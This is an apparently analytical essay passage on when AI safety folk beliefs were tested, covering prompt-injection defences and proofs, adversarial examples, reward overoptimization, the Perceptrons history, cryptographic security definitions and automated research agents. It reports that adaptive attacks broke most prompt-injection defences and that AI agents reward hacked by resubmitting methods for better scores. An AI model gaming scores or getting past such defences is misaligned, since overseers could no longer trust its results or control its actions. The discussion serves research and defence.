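Other work from 2026 examines defences that the impossibility theorems don't cover. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks from an attacking model that adapted to each failure. Every defence that relied on the target model to protect itself eventually broke. Only a filter in ordinary application code, which checks each response before the user sees it, held up, leaking nothing in 15,000 attacks. The attacks were meant to extract secrets planted in advance, which a program can recognize much more easily than, for example, misleading advice.

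In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) proves that untrusted text cannot authorize an agent's actions. A program outside the model gives each source of text a fixed level of trust, and only sufficiently trusted sources can authorize an action. Because there are finitely many levels, Shkolnikov could prove this by checking the combinations. The proof does not cover the model's answers, whose resistance to manipulation could only be measured. The system resisted 94% of attempts to manipulate its answers on new test cases and 87% under adaptive attack. A hostile web page could still distort a summary, but it could not make the agent send a payment.

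Two papers from November give conditions under which an injection is harmless even if the model obeys it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that injections do no harm if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, a monitor withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. This holds whatever plan the agent is following. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) proves a similar result for any class of requests that a monitor reliably denies once untrusted text may have influenced the agent. The reasoning is close to that behind Meta's Rule of Two and CaMeL.

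These theorems also have conditions. The one in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* covers injections that trigger a single tool call. If an attacker can inject a whole program, the agent must also run in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer. The agent must not regain the withdrawn tools either, which is awkward if it handles one request after another. If an injected instruction could trigger the email tool, an agent that has read a web page can't email anyone a summary of it, so the designer has to decide which tasks to give up.

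## The cases compared by timing, cost and effect

Researchers tested some of these beliefs within about a year but left others untested for six years. Few beliefs have a recorded starting date, so the table's second column gives the earliest time when people clearly held or disputed each one.

| Belief | In circulation by | First proper test | Delay | Result | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
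| Every defence against adversarial examples gets broken | 2016 | 2017 | About 1 year | Attackers got past 30 of 32 defences | Adaptive attacks became standard in papers on image defences |
| Adversarial examples are inevitable | Early 2018 | 2018 (theorem), 2019 (its assumption) | About 1 year | Correct theorem, but real images don't meet its assumption | Theorists measured real images, and work on defences continued |
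| Reusing test sets inflates scores | The 2010s | 2018 | Probably several years | Mostly false | Researchers kept reusing test sets, and another team applied the method to language models |
| A proxy reward fails if optimized hard enough | 2016 (1975 in economics) | 2022 | About 6 years | Often true, with exceptions | Researchers adopted the curves, and theorists adopted the definition |
| Reward hacking is a local nuisance | 2022, when Ajeya Cotra argued the opposite | 2025 | About 3 years | False in several experiments | Anthropic began to use inoculation prompting |
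| Prompt injection gets past every defence | September 2022 | Early 2025 | About 2½ years | Two teams broke all the defences they attacked | Stricter testing at some companies, with no clear effect on design |
| Prompt injection is impossible to prevent | September 2022 | December 2025 to June 2026 | Over 3 years | Correct proofs of narrower claims | Little so far |

Most of the longer delays had a practical cause. Measuring overoptimization was impractical because it needed a huge number of human judgments, until Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a gold reward model. Designers of prompt-injection defences had no standard automated attack to download. Image researchers, by contrast, had published defences, free image collections and an exact limit on what the attacker could do, so two or three people could run a test within months.

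Test-set reuse is the exception, because any laboratory could have checked it years earlier. To check it on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues needed 2,000 new images and two graduate students to label them. The delay seems more likely to have come from a lack of credit for checking than from a lack of means.

The length of the delay is a poor predictor of how much a test changed. The results that changed everyday work gave people something to use: a way to attack a defence, a curve for deciding when to stop, or one line of instructions to add during training. The theorems mostly led to more theoretical work.

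### Designs that came before the proofs

The designs for limiting the damage from prompt injection came before the proofs that it cannot be prevented, so the proofs cannot have led to the designs. CaMeL appeared in March 2025, the six design patterns in June and Meta's Rule of Two in October. The earliest of the four proofs, Vassilev's preprint, came out that December, and the other three followed between April and June 2026.

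If anything, practice influenced the theory. The inseparability paper exempts designs like CaMeL, and the theorems of November 2026 support a rule close to the one Meta had already published. LeCun described this order in the dispute over alchemy, with the artifact coming first and the theory later.

The proofs could still help engineers get money for isolating agents in future, since a manager may find a theorem more persuasive than Willison's blog posts. But there is no documented case of this yet, and a misread theorem might also lead a manager to cancel useful work on making models harder to fool.

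### What the delays cost

The 30 broken image defences came from 27 papers, because the ten detectors of 2017 came from seven. Nasr and colleagues also attacked twelve language-model defences, most of whose papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Together, these make 39 projects. If each took one person a year, which is only a guess, the designers spent about 39 person-years on these defences, which did not work as reported.

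Earlier tests would have saved only part of that. The thirteen image defences in the 2020 study came after two rounds of broken defences, and their designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Researchers also learned from how some of the failed defences broke. If earlier testing had prevented four of the twelve language-model defences, it would have saved about four person-years of work.

The cost to people who trusted the published figures could be much larger. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2%, but an adaptive attacker succeeded 96% of the time. A company that let an agent read email and send payments because of the reported rate would have underestimated its exposure to such an attacker by a factor of 48. Nobody has counted how many companies did this or how much they lost.

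Benchmarks give a clearer measure of delay. Companies reported scores on SWE-bench Verified for up to 18 months before OpenAI published its audit and abandoned the benchmark. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, after five months. The second check came sooner because people had learned what to look for.

All these estimates depend on what would have happened if the tests had come earlier, which nobody can observe. A careful attack on prompt-injection defences in 2023 might have pushed companies towards isolating their agents, or it might have had no effect, because models at the time could do little harm and customers wanted features.

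The cases are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to remember tests that changed practice. Suppose researchers test 100 beliefs and ten of the tests change practice. If people remember all ten of those but only nine of the other 90, more than half of the tests they remember changed practice, compared with 10% of all the tests. The seven cases are not independent either. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the main attack studies on both image classifiers and language models, so the similarity between those two cases partly reflects one person's methods.

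### *Perceptrons* and the end of early neural networks

Formalizing can also do harm if people think a theorem covers more than it does. The best-known example is *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron was an early neural network, and Minsky and Papert proved that its simplest form, with a single trainable layer, can't compute certain functions.

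The smallest example has two inputs, each 0 or 1. The perceptron multiplies them by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. Suppose it should output 1 when exactly one input is 1.

1. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so *t* is at least 0.
2. With only the first input on, the output must be 1, so *w*₁ is greater than *t*. For the same reason, *w*₂ is greater than *t*.
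3. With both inputs on, the total is therefore greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*. The perceptron outputs 1 when it should output 0.

No amount of training lets a single-layer perceptron compute exclusive-or, but adding a second layer does. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit fires when the first is on and the second is off. In 1969, researchers had not worked out how to train networks with several layers. Minsky and Papert were pessimistic about such networks, but this was their judgment and they had not proved it.

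*A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) disputes the usual story that the proofs halted neural-network research until the 1980s. Olazaran argues that people came to read the proofs as a judgment against all neural networks because this reading helped to legitimize symbolic AI, a rival approach that was becoming established. Symbolic AI programs reason by applying explicit rules to symbols.

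His doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), contains much of the evidence. Two other groups, Bernard Widrow's and one at the research institute SRI, had already left neural networks before the book appeared. The US defence agency ARPA, which had the largest budgets for such work, had chosen symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI research at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" the book. Denicoff thought this was because Rosenblatt offered no large practical benefit.

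In 1971, Richard O'Brien, a colleague of Rosenblatt's at Cornell, blamed the loss of money on the Mansfield amendment, a provision in the Pentagon's 1970 budget that limited its research funding to work of direct military relevance. He dated the loss later than Denicoff does, but neither blames the theorems.

Olazaran starts from the view that evidence alone never settles a scientific controversy, so he was likely to find institutional causes. But the dates of the lost grants and departures don't depend on that view, and they make it hard to believe that the book started the decline. He also gives the book a role, as the last of the pressures that made symbolic AI look like the only credible approach. David Block, a collaborator of Rosenblatt's, objected in a 1970 review that the single-layer machine was "not at all what a Perceptron enthusiast would consider a typical Perceptron". The objection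 was correct but had little effect. The theorems probably gave people who had already left the field a reason not to come back.

It is unclear how much harm this did. Marshall Yovits, who had supported Rosenblatt's work while at the Office of Naval Research, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time.

The inevitability theorems for adversarial examples didn't do similar damage, though they might have. Within about a year, other researchers had published a measurement of how far real images were from satisfying the theorems' assumption. Block, by contrast, could only point to promising results on networks with more layers. A theorem about a narrow class of systems is less likely to mislead a field if researchers can soon test whether the systems people care about belong to that class.

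### The effort of testing and the credit for it

Someone who spends six months testing a belief could have built something instead. How much this matters depends on the test. Kwa and colleagues needed about 13 hours on one graphics processor to check two reward models, while Nasr and colleagues organized a competition with hundreds of people. If people in a field already act on a belief, as CaMeL's designers did, even an easy test may teach them nothing useful.

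In many cases, credit is scarcer than effort. Reviewers give little credit for confirming a common belief, so the researchers best placed to test one have a reason to leave the job to someone else.

Many AI safety researchers outside universities publish on forums such as LessWrong and never submit to a conference. Critics say that papers reach experts the researchers don't know, force researchers to write clearly, and expose work that repeats older results. Most of these benefits go to other people, so researchers who consider only their own interests will write too few papers. Some critics therefore want funders to make grants conditional on publishing papers.

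Defenders of the forums reply that readers' comments arrive much faster than reviews, and that preparing conference papers can halve the time left for research. They also point out that academic incentives distort research too, by encouraging authors to exaggerate how original their results are and to split one result into several papers.

The defenders are partly right about tests of folk beliefs. The failed attempt to find reward-seeking in Olmo 3 was a course project posted on a forum, and a conference might well have rejected it as a negative result on one model. But a test can correct a belief only among people who hear about it, and many engineers who build graders don't read AI safety forums. A preprint avoids most of the delay of peer review and is easier for outsiders to find and cite than a forum post.

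### What definitions did for cryptography

Cryptography is the most encouraging precedent for formalizing. Designers used to support their ciphers with informal arguments, and people considered a cipher secure until somebody broke it. Defences for machine-learning models are in much the same position now.

In the early 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave a definition of secure encryption that cryptographers now usually present as a game. The attacker chooses two messages. The defender picks one at random and encrypts it, and the attacker has to guess which one it was. Guessing blindly wins half the time, so the attacker's advantage is

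|Pr(correct guess) − ½|.

A scheme is secure if this advantage is negligible for every attacker with realistic computing power.

The definition immediately ruled out schemes that people had considered reasonable. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message. If a scheme always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, the attacker can encrypt both candidate messages, compare the results with the defender's ciphertext, and always identify which message the defender encrypted. The textbook version of RSA, a widely used scheme, has this flaw. Designers had to add randomness, even if nobody had yet exploited the flaw in a particular product.

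A security proof then shows that anyone who could win the game could also solve a mathematical problem that experts consider hard. The proof still relies on a folk belief, because nobody has proved that the problem is hard. But hundreds of schemes can rest on a few such assumptions, and many people try to refute each assumption. A machine-learning defence usually rests on an assumption of its own that only its designers have examined.

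The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have argued since 2004 that the phrase "provable security" overstates what the proofs guarantee. They discuss OAEP, a method of preparing messages for encryption that Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published in 1994 with a security proof. Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof in 2001, after the method had entered industry standards. Others soon repaired the proof for RSA, the case that mattered most. A definition can also leave out something an attacker can use. The encryption game, for example, does not include timing, and Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that timing a computer's calculations can reveal its secret key.

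Machine learning has a harder problem than cryptographers, who could define their goal exactly. Nobody can write a formula that decides whether an answer is helpful or harmful in every context. Rando and colleagues made the same complaint about jailbreaks. A definition that left out much of what people mean by harm could lead developers to protect the wrong thing.

Permissions are much easier to define than harm. A program can check whether text from a stranger caused a payment, or whether a document went to someone without access to it. This is why CaMeL and Shkolnikov's system have guarantees about an agent's actions but not about the truth of its summaries. The cryptographic precedent supports more work on such guarantees, but it gives much less reason to expect a proof that a model's answers are harmless.

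### Proofs that cost almost nothing

AI has greatly reduced the work of proving theorems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results by an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release contained 722 papers, around 45% of them with code for the proof checker Lean, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers.

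A person still has to check that the statement in the code is the intended one. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is never equal to *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample, and Lean would accept no proof of the statement. But a mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove can go unnoticed, as when Bhatt and colleagues at first proved a theorem whose condition no prompt could meet.

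Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. Reading the formal statement can also take a lot of work. The definitions behind one formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, take up more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard library.

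*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) welcomes AI's ability to prove theorems but warns that a badly run rush to formalize everything would probably do "lasting damage". Unlike mathematical objects, "prompt", "defence" and "harm" have no agreed definitions, so an AI system could produce hundreds of correct impossibility theorems about prompt injection, each with slightly different assumptions. These might not help anyone protect an agent, and readers already misreport the four such theorems that exist.

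### Automated researchers

Experiments are getting cheaper too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten failures in small open models, including reward hacking and prompt injection. Five agents at a time read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Each attempt got about half an hour of training on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on several benchmarks and rejected methods that made the model much less capable.

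The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour each, five agents cost roughly $130 in that time, excluding the graphics processors and the initial literature search. A human researcher working the full eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200.

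The comparison gives the agents an advantage, since the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. An agent has nothing to optimize if a failure has no benchmark, and training against only one benchmark produced methods that did not generalize.

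The choice of benchmark is therefore very important. The agents worked against fixed benchmarks, and fixed attacks made many prompt-injection defences look secure. The team also tested the methods in simulated adversarial conversations, which is a harder check but not the same as an expert attacking one defence for weeks. Automated researchers given a static test for prompt injection may repeat the mistakes of 2023 and 2024, faster and at lower cost.

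Monitors also caught the agents reward hacking in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. None of the methods the team reported came from these attempts.

### Choosing what to prove or measure

If proofs and experiments take little effort, the bottleneck may be deciding which ones are worth doing. AI models are weaker at this. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time. They estimate that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time; random guessing would score 50%. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so the model is clearly worse than people and may be only slightly better than chance.

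Other studies also find that models choose problems poorly. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers of human research communities in four areas and found that the models' taste was much worse than the communities'.

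Measuring taste by agreement with researchers could give a low score to a model that judges ideas better than they do. *IdeaTaste* reports some evidence against this concern. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared. Those ideas looked like weak directions rather than opportunities people had missed. But the experts could share the community's blind spots, and only following up some of the unpopular ideas would show whether they do.

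People are still needed for more than choosing the problem. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave AI agents the fixed goal of matching the gains from a training method that humans had recently invented and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of those gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computation. So agents can search well among variations of known methods and still struggle to invent a new one.

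Testing folk beliefs about model failures rarely requires a major invention. Someone has to turn "prompt injection is unavoidable" into a claim about particular defences, attackers and levels of usefulness, and decide what result would change a design. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) makes a similar point about safety research in general. AI can take over tasks with a score anyone can check, but people still have to decide which scores are worth raising.

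When tests take less work, it also makes sense to check beliefs that people are nearly sure of. In the earlier example of filters and redesign, a field that was 98% confident and already acted on its belief had very little to gain from a test. That gain might have been too small to justify months of expert work, but it could justify an afternoon of an agent's time. The test still has to be reliable, and an automated attacker that gives up too early could easily be wrong often enough to make the result worthless.
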